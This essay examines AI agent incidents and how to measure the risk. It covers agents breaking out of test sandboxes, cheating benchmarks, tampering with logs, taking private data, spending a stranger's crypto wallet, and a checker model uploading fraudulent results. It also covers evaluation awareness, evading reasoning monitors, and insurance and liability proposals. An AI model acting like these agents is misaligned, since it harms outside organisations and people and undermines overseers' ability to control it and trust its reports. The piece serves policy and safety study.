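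Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious.

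The investigation's narrow dates were a more serious limit than the redactions. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July, which left out most of what happened in May and June. An investigator would need to study those weeks to judge whether the company ignored warnings, but the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted developers to give outsiders the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. The investigators had neither, since OpenAI chose the dates and the redactions.

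### The incidents that came out later

Outsiders found one earlier episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

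On 16 September it promised regular disclosure and published six reports, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By mid-October the public list had grown to 19 incidents, dating from January to 6 October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The newest batch described four events from June, three of which OpenAI had discovered only in August or September:

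- A model found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it. Its written reasoning considered whether it had permission and concluded that the money might be abandoned.
- A model that was supposed to look for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not mention this in its answer.
- A model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it.
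- A model that was under instructions to stay off the internet used outside services anyway, and continued after it had finished its task.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had entered Australia's national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, four of them Australian government bodies. OpenAI warned Australia as part of a review it began only after the July attack. No authority has publicly reported harm to a patient.

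In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its systems and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits to articles, though readers never saw the edits. The agents had also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool, and had sent millions of automated requests that may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). The possible link became public five months after the outage.

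Sözcü reported the same month that agents had also taken 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users and put them on outside websites. OpenAI could not warn the users because it had removed the information linking the images to their accounts. The people affected may never find out. If they don't, they can't complain or sue, and a count of complaints would miss them.

### Anthropic, Meta and the rest

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came about three months after the first test, a much longer gap than for Hugging Face, and the public account is Anthropic's own. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta has also said that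 its AI systems hacked into places where they should not have been, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Many were less serious than breaking into another company, but they make it unlikely that the problem is limited to OpenAI. OpenAI features most in the public record partly because its agents did something spectacular, and partly because it then searched its logs, published a list and received a subpoena. The length of such a list depends partly on how thoroughly a developer searches.

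### Where the figure of 80 comes from

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit cites 80-odd losses of control. The figure is OpenAI's own count, and the state could not break it down. His office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms.

Bonta told the public that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", according to IBTimes UK. This is an overstatement, because the state knows that OpenAI counted more than 80 events but not what most of them were or how serious each was.

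NPR notes that the figure is higher than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. It cannot be compared directly with the 19 published reports or the roughly 100 notified organisations. One loss of control might affect ten organisations, or none. If all 19 reports are among the 80, at least 60 events remain unpublished, some perhaps very minor. A list of each event's date, model and consequence would resolve most of these uncertainties without revealing how any safeguard failed.

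### Tests as a substitute for casualties

Toxicologists also have to assess a danger before anyone has died of it, and they often use animals. In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they painted with cigarette tar developed skin cancer. The cigarette companies' *Frank Statement*, published weeks later and partly a reply to such experiments, called them inconclusive. Studies of human smokers also linked smoking to cancer, though a mouse's back is a poor model of a human lung.

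AI developers and governments now run experiments that play a similar role. They put a model in an artificial setting, often with its safeguards off, and record whether it does something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, it estimated, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

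That experiment measured what a model can do when told to attack. A later one measured attacks that nobody had requested, so it bears more directly on loss of control. In September The Next Web reported AISI's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards turned off. In a full simulation, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, did so in 6.3%.

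### From a simulation to the world

Toxicologists commonly set the human limit for a substance at a hundredth of the highest dose that does not harm test animals. One factor of ten allows for differences between species and the other for differences among people. AI testers have no agreed factor for getting from test results to real-world risk, and there are reasons to think a test could either overstate or understate that risk.

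AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real company might have stopped an attack early. AISI's version of Astra also lacked the safeguards in the version customers use. Like a high dose, these conditions were chosen to make an effect visible, so the percentages are not forecasts. But ten tries with a limited budget may not find everything a model can do, so a failure to complete an attack is weak evidence of safety.

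AI safety tests have a further problem that animal tests in toxicology do not, because a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55% of the runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's documentation for a newer model, which "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra" and was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. He takes this to mean that later models will recognise almost every test.

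The evidence is mixed on whether tests make models look safer than they are. On 3 December OpenAI reported that models that reason more about how someone will judge them had obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. OpenAI also said that tests on fixed tasks cover only known risks, and that tests in which other AI agents hunt for bad behaviour do not show how often it occurs in real use. It prefers to combine both kinds of test with monitoring of real work. That is sensible, although outsiders can repeat the tests but cannot see the monitoring.

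Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages themselves, much as animal tests are better at showing which of two chemicals is more toxic than at predicting human deaths. Under the same conditions, Astra made the unrequested attack almost five times as often as its predecessor. This comparison would be less reliable if one model recognised the simulation more often than the other.

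The July attack also shows that a model's behaviour in tests matters even if it would behave perfectly in ordinary use. The agents broke into real servers during a test. A developer whose experiments can reach other people's computers cannot dismiss a bad result by saying that the model misbehaves only in experiments.

### Could anyone score these events?

The NRC's scoring method needs an agreed sequence of steps to a disaster, which AI researchers lack. Suppose the Hugging Face attack would have become a catastrophe if agents had also attacked something that lives depend on and its defenders had failed. An analyst who put the chances of these two steps at 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 would get a score of 1 in 1,000, enough for a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. Another who chose 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 would get one in a million, just enough to count as a precursor. Both sets of numbers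 are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

Analysts could do better with a narrower question, such as how likely an agent under test is to break into an outside organisation. That accident has happened several times, so its steps are known. The sandbox fails, the agent finds a target, the target's defences fail, and nobody at the developer notices in time. Analysts could use the developer's logs to estimate a failure rate for each step. METR has asked companies to log such events systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and health care, where formal systems collect enough reports of accidents and near misses for analysts to study patterns as well as single cases. But it defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm, which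 would exclude an escape that harmed nobody.

Calculating a rate also requires the number of test and training runs behind OpenAI's 80 losses of control, which the company has not published. The number of agents in the July attack can't be used instead. About 700 took part, according to California, but they shared tools and messages, so this was closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. The 80 events may also be linked. According to OpenAI's report, the research agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained during the weeks when the first one existed. If one fault in training caused many of the incidents, correcting it could prevent most future ones, and overlooking it could lead to many more.

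The definitions are also unsettled. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an international AI incident monitor. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the July attack as disruption of critical infrastructure. The monitor labels this classification as written by an AI system. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data, and few people would put it in the same category as a power station.

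Late discovery of incidents makes trends hard to judge. Since OpenAI took two or three months to find several of the June incidents, few reported incidents in the autumn might mean only that nobody had yet searched the logs. Automated checking does not solve this. In the hospital-data case, another AI model marked some of the answers correct without consistently flagging how the first model had got them. In the incident of 6 October, according to Financiarul, the model assigned to do the checking tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results.

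### A warning, or a badly built laboratory?

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", the result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Each explanation suits the party giving it, because the whole industry shares a danger that comes from a new kind of technology, while a court can order a negligent company to fix the danger it caused.

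There is good evidence for the narrower reading. OpenAI had told the models to hack and had removed the safeguards its products carry, which it says would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The agents were trying to get test answers, and Hugging Face stopped them. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, emphasises missed signs and weak governance, which a better-run company could put right. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

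The other incidents weaken this reading, because many had nothing to do with hacking tests. The first agent in May was filling in a spreadsheet, and it tried and failed to reach the internet when it could not open the files it needed. Another was looking for public information when it entered an organisation's internal system. OpenAI concluded that the July breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In September, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, suggested a possible cause in how models are trained. If a scoring program fails to detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the cheating, and training makes the model more likely to cheat again. If he is right, a stronger sandbox would contain the behaviour without removing it, and it could appear in a released model.

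If the test conditions were at fault, break-ins should become rare as OpenAI isolates its tests, and models should keep to their limits in ordinary work. If the fault lies in how developers train models, attempts to get around restrictions should continue even when the isolation works. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if OpenAI published a monthly count of blocked attempts, using the same definition each month and giving the number of runs. OpenAI has promised more monitoring, but its public list covers selected incidents and does not include such a count.

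## Does insurers' refusal to cover AI catastrophe measure the danger?

OpenAI decides which of its agents' escapes to publish, and it has reasons to keep the published list short. An insurer has more reason to estimate a risk accurately, because it pays claims with its own money if it charges too little and loses customers to competitors if it charges too much. The public could therefore learn from insurers' prices that a technology is dangerous before anyone is hurt.

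Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to accept a risk, at what price and up to what limit. It usually starts with the expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. If one warehouse in 500 burns down each year and costs $10 million to replace, the expected loss is $20,000 a year per warehouse. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for error, and might charge $30,000. An outsider who knows only the premium and the limit can infer that, unless the insurer is selling at a loss, it thinks the yearly chance of a total loss is at most 3 in 1,000.

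### The reactor pools of 1957

Insurers had to decide whether to cover nuclear power before any commercial reactor had had an accident. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but uncertainty about liability kept many away, according to Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021), written for a group of nuclear contractors. Insurance executives studied the hazards and concluded that they were insurable. But customers wanted higher coverage limits than any one company could offer, so the insurers formed pools, as *Basic Framework of Nuclear Insurance* explains.

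In February 1957, Time (1957) reported that the largest liability pool would offer up to $50 million of cover per plant, and that cover for a power reactor would cost $1,000 a year per $1 million. That price implies that the chance of a full payout in any year was at most 1 in 1,000. The same year, the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion for the chance of the worst accident.

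The gap does not show that the insurers thought the government was wrong, because their premium also had to cover small accidents, expenses and public fear. Butler (1959), in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, wrote that the factor hardest to assess was people's "unreasoning concern" about radiation. An insurer prices the claims it expects to pay, which can include groundless ones and can leave out real harm that nobody manages to prove, such as a leukaemia that appears decades later.

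The commission's report estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The report assumed the worst possible weather and a reactor with no containment building. Private insurers offered $60 million in cover, less than 1% of the estimated property damage.

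Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Plant owners had to buy the $60 million of private cover, and the government promised up to $500 million more, according to a memo in the Ford Library. The Act also capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8% of the official worst case.

### How critics and defenders read it

Multinational Monitor describes the Act as a surrender to an ultimatum, because the industry would not go ahead with the first commercial reactor unless Congress limited its liability. On this reading, the people who knew reactors best would not risk their own companies on them, and the low coverage limits insurers offered confirmed their doubts.

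Brown emphasises the victims. A private company could not have paid for a very large accident and would have gone bankrupt, so the Act guaranteed that some money would be available to them. The insurers could also point to their low claims. According to an industry account, *Price-Anderson Act*, these had at one point led the pools to refund $9.7 million of the $12.7 million they had collected in premiums.

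The refunds show that the insurers had overcharged for the first $60 million, but they don't measure the risk of losses in the billions above it, which nobody had insured. The claims from Three Mile Island in 1979 don't measure that risk either, because very little radiation escaped. The pools had $140 million available and paid about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. Fukushima released a great deal of radiation and has cost more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, so the 1957 figure was not absurd.

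The limits have been a poor guide to safety ever since. Congress gave the original Act ten years because it expected private insurers to take over once reactors had a track record, but insurers had not done so by 1966, according to EBSCO. Plant owners now buy $500 million of private cover per site, according to NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is less than the $60 million available in 1957, which would be worth nearly $700 million today. If the limit measured danger, it should have risen after thousands of reactor-years without a large claim.

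One reason it has not risen is that Congress found another source of money. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to $24.7 million a year for each reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The plant's insurance and these contributions together come to more than $16 billion.

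### What AI developers can buy

AI developers now face a shortage of insurance, as nuclear companies did in 1957. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy covering up to $50 million of losses from errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from October 2026. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, head of Marsh's insurance-broking arm, said there was too little capacity to cover every risk the AI boom was creating. Both men make money by arranging cover, but Anthropic told investors much the same in its prospectus, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

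Ordinary business policies are also changing. Many American insurers use standard wording written by Verisk. In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, one clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Verisk is considering another for AI agents.

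Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley proposed to bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Childress (2026) pointed out in April, in *“A-Eye” On Coverage*, that existing policies still covered many AI losses. By November the exclusions were spreading, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

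Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. The broker Aon puts the silent share above 90%. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the same figure to a report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI cover. Aon staff helped write that report, so both figures probably come from a single estimate.

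Silent cover is not evidence of safety, because insurers accepted the risk without assessing it. American insurers used to cover terrorism in the same way, at no extra charge. Many stopped covering it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion.

### What a capped price can reveal

If the developer that might cause a $1 trillion loss has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A policy capped at $50 million covers only $50,000 of that, and would cover no more if the disaster were ten times as large.

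The policy would also have to pay for ordinary mistakes. In the table, which uses invented numbers, these cost the insurer $1 million a year on average.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected loss to the public | Insurer's share under a $50 million limit | Insurer's total, with ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $5,000 | $1,005,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
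| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

When the chance of catastrophe rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the insurer's cost rises by less than 5%. An outsider could not tell this increase from a change in the insurer's profit margin. From a premium of $1.05 million, an outsider could infer only that the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at no more than about 2%.

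### Why an insurer says no

A refusal is even harder to interpret, because an insurer would refuse to cover a $1 trillion loss from almost any cause. It would need enough capital to pay the claim, and all American property and casualty insurers together have only a little over $1 trillion. If investors wanted a 10% return on the $1 trillion set aside, the cover would cost $100 billion a year, which is a hundred times the expected loss if the annual chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $1 million a year, but the capital costs just as much. Ordinary policies are far cheaper because insurers use the same capital to back many unrelated policies, but they couldn't do that with a policy that tied up almost all the industry's capital.

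Insurers also turn down much smaller AI risks, for reasons that have different implications.

- **Claims are likely.** AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI's potential to trigger claims would "likely increase over time". This is a judgment about danger, but it concerns everyday claims. An insurer can expect many lawsuits over chatbots without believing that AI might kill thousands of people.
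- **Nobody knows the odds.** AI models are hard to audit, and responsibility for a failure may be split between developers, suppliers and users, as Auger (2025), in *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage*, explains. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the main difficulty. An underwriter whose estimates range from one in 100 to one in a million may simply decline, and would do the same for a harmless novelty with no track record.
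- **Many claims could arrive together.** Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could bear a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not one fault that hit thousands of customers at once. If a faulty model cost each of 10,000 policyholders $1 million, the bill would be $10 billion, although no single customer had suffered a disaster.
- **The wording is unclear.** An insurer may exclude AI from a general policy only to avoid arguing later about what the policy meant, and then sell AI cover separately. Studer wrote to leading insurers that the exclusions would cause more disputes, not fewer.

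Only the first of these reasons measures danger, and insurers do not publish how much weight they give each one. Prices for individual developers would be more useful, but none are public. If one insurer offered the same cover to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at different prices, or refused only one of them, outsiders would learn something about the individual companies.

### When insurance makes an activity safer

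An insurance price that reveals little about the danger could still be useful if the coverage came with conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm, given that insured companies have less reason to be careful because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier customers more, making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing those that ignore safety rules. Trout also notes that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and have encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information to avoid liability.

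He concludes that insurance is most useful against rare disasters that hurt people other than the company's customers, because bystanders cannot punish a company by buying elsewhere and managers tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. He thinks frontier AI fits this description, and adds that developers are racing for market share and might be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

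Trout thinks the market will not provide this kind of insurance without a law. He would require developers to buy cover for catastrophes only, ideally from one specialised insurer that they own jointly, and would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. Weil also wants compulsory cover, as part of his plan for punitive damages. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from such a law, though he says the company did not fund the research.

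The amount of cover matters a great deal. The same developer had only $200 billion to lose. At annual odds of one in a thousand, that is an expected loss of $200 million a year, so it had no financial reason to buy a $500 million safeguard. An insurer would have to cover another $300 billion to raise their combined expected loss to $500 million a year. Cover equal to the whole $16 billion nuclear fund would add only $16 million a year. That could still justify cheap precautions, such as having an outside engineer check whether a test network can reach the internet, a check that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

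In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report behind the 90% figure, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) set out how insurers could offer more cover. The length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims go out of date too quickly to set prices. The report proposes using test results and a shared database of incidents instead. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but a $5 billion policy would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss. For the worst cases, including loss of control, they suggest a mutual insurer for developers, special liability rules and government support.

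Some insurers already price AI policies partly on simulated tests of how often a model makes mistakes, which the *Journal* article calls a "de facto audit". Such tests suit errors like a chatbot inventing refund policies, but are less useful for rare, deliberate misbehaviour, especially if the model can tell that it is being tested. Insurers may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents.

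*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on an OECD site, recommends copying cyber insurance, in which applicants answer long questionnaires about their safeguards and pay less if the answers are good. This depends on applicants answering accurately. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the new White House AI task force, has suggested a harsher incentive. Under the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, staff would report safety problems internally, and he said an insurer might in some cases cite such a report to deny executives cover against personal liability. That threat could lead executives to fix problems or to keep them out of the reports.

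### A brake on adoption, and a public backstop

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the exclusions as an economic problem. Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, and one of his four proposals is a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues report that some 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. But fear of errors is not the same as lack of insurance, and the same report says that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. PYMNTS notes that some people in the insurance industry think the warnings about coverage are exaggerated to sell new products.

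If insurers' retreat slows anyone down, it will mostly be businesses that use AI. Developers have kept training more capable models without catastrophe cover. The companies that refused to build reactors in the 1950s had large existing businesses to lose, whereas investors in a young AI company can lose only what they put in.

A backstop could make this worse. If Congress also capped developers' liability, as it did for reactors, and set the cap at $16 billion, the developer in the example would have $16 million a year at stake instead of $200 million, and even less reason to buy the safeguard. Congress could instead share insurers' losses without capping what developers owe. It already does this for terrorism insurance after a large attack, although neither the government nor the insurers pay for losses above $100 billion in a year. That programme expires in 2027, and the think tank FDD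 (2025) wants Congress to add similar support for cyber insurance when it renews the programme. FDD says the government could recover its costs afterwards at almost no expense to taxpayers.

Neither programme prices the risk of the largest losses. The government charges insurers no premium in advance for the terrorism backstop. Under Price-Anderson, Congress fixed the fee for the government's share at $30 a year per megawatt of a reactor's heat output, so nobody had to estimate the odds of a meltdown.

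Catastrophe bonds could put a price on the risk. Investors buy the bond, earn extra interest, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If they accept 3% a year above a safe investment, they presumably think the yearly chance of losing everything is no more than about 3%. The bond would need a precise definition of the disaster, which is easier to write for a hurricane, where wind speed can be measured, than for a loss of control over AI. The price would also leave out the worst outcome, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for a disaster that nobody survives.

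## Could a developer be made to pay for a disaster that nearly happened?

A developer has little financial reason to fear losses beyond what its assets and available insurance would cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge it for the risk of such losses before they happen, while it can still pay.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making developers pay for near-disasters through punitive damages, the money a court awards beyond the plaintiff's loss to punish and deter. If an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay the victims damages for the catastrophic risk as well as for their own losses.

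### Putting a price on a near miss

Weil's main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients fall ill, and each loses $100,000. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000. The company was lucky that the system revealed its dishonesty over something small, because a more patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

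*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil explains the calculation, gives one plaintiff's punitive award, *S*, as

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected loss from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages, judged from what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damages to expect from the system.
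- *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, it is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, so *N* is $1 billion. The developer can expect ten lawsuits, each over $5 million in ordinary damages and all equally related to the catastrophe. Each plaintiff receives a tenth of *N*, or $100 million, in punitive damages, so the developer pays $1.05 billion in total instead of $50 million. A $300 million safeguard that halved the catastrophic risk would be worth buying, because it would save $500 million in punitive damages.

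Suppose one of the ten lawsuits is about a chatbot that ruined a customer's business by inventing tax rules, and that the precaution against this reduces the risk of catastrophe only a fifth as much as the precautions in the other nine cases. That plaintiff's award falls to about $22 million, and the other nine rise to about $109 million each. The total is still $1 billion, because the last part of the formula only moves money between plaintiffs. If all ten lawsuits were about invented tax rules, each would count as average, and the customers would share $1 billion for a danger that had almost nothing to do with their losses. In a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. A court would have to apply that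 as a separate test.

Weil worries that developers might eliminate small incidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. His formula reduces the incentive to do this. If a developer cut the expected number of lawsuits from ten to five but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, each plaintiff would receive $200 million, and the total would stay the same. The developer would avoid these damages only if it prevented every lawsuit.

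### Dangers that give no warning

The proposal works only if small failures, or "warning shots", happen much more often than catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times what a company and its insurers can pay, but with ten, only ten times that amount. For a developer that can pay $200 billion, covering a $10 trillion catastrophe would require at least 50 warning shots per catastrophe. Covering human extinction, at the $30 quadrillion Johnson calculated in his article on the Large Hadron Collider, would require 150,000.

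The drug-trial example leaves out the chance that the system hurts no patients and so gives no warning. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that it would hurt any. The company would pay $2 billion one time in ten, so the risk would cost it $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected loss. Jurors could correct this by using the harm that could have been expected in advance for *C*ₜ, which would raise the total award to $20 billion. But Weil suggests calculating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done.

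In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said the rule could work without anyone ever paying such an award, because companies need only expect them. He also accepted that lawmakers would need other tools for dangers that are unlikely to produce near misses. The researchers most worried about losing control of AI describe a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and such a system would produce no plaintiffs before then.

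### Strict liability and compulsory cover

A plaintiff must win the case to get punitive damages, so Weil also wants strict liability. He compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether a driver was texting, but seldom whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. He expects courts to be just as reluctant to ask whether a developer should have released a model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a plaintiff may be unable to name a precaution that would have worked. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, adds that only the companies have access to the evidence of carelessness.

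Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts can find an activity itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

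He also thinks strict liability works badly when the possible loss exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. This is a good argument against strict liability alone, but a weaker one against Weil's whole plan, because *N* would be $10 billion for one release and $50 billion for the other, and the developer would face that difference in any near-miss case.

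The plan's third part is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only after persuading an insurer to cover that amount or investors to put up the money. This would restrain managers who don't believe the danger is real. Weil told AXRP that policies currently stop at about $10 billion, while Trout thinks insurers could cover all or most of a $20 billion loss. Any possible loss above what the developer could insure would count towards *N*. However, some states, including California and New York, forbid insurers from covering punitive damages.

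### The Supreme Court's limits

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a $145 million punitive damages award violated the constitutional right to due process. A Utah jury had awarded it to a couple whose car insurer had refused to settle a claim against them. Their ordinary damages came to $1 million. The Court wrote that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be acceptable, and that the limit might be one to one where ordinary damages are already substantial.

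In the ten-lawsuit example the ratio is 20 to 1. A nine-to-one limit would cut each punitive award to $45 million, so the developer would pay $450 million in punitive damages for a $1 billion risk. A one-to-one limit would reduce that total to $50 million. In the drug-trial example the ratio is 200 to 1, so a nine-to-one limit would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $90 million.

The Court has left some room for harm that nearly happened. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. The main opinion quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, though he could have shot their owner. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm it had in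 mind was harm to the plaintiff. It also said that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which makes up nearly all of *N*.

Weil replies that a statute could warn companies in advance, which would meet the Court's demand for fair notice. But the statute would not clearly meet the objection in *Williams* that a company cannot properly defend itself against claims about injuries to people who are not in court. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the charge as a civil penalty. The *State Farm* ratio would then not apply directly, and nobody would need to be injured first, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

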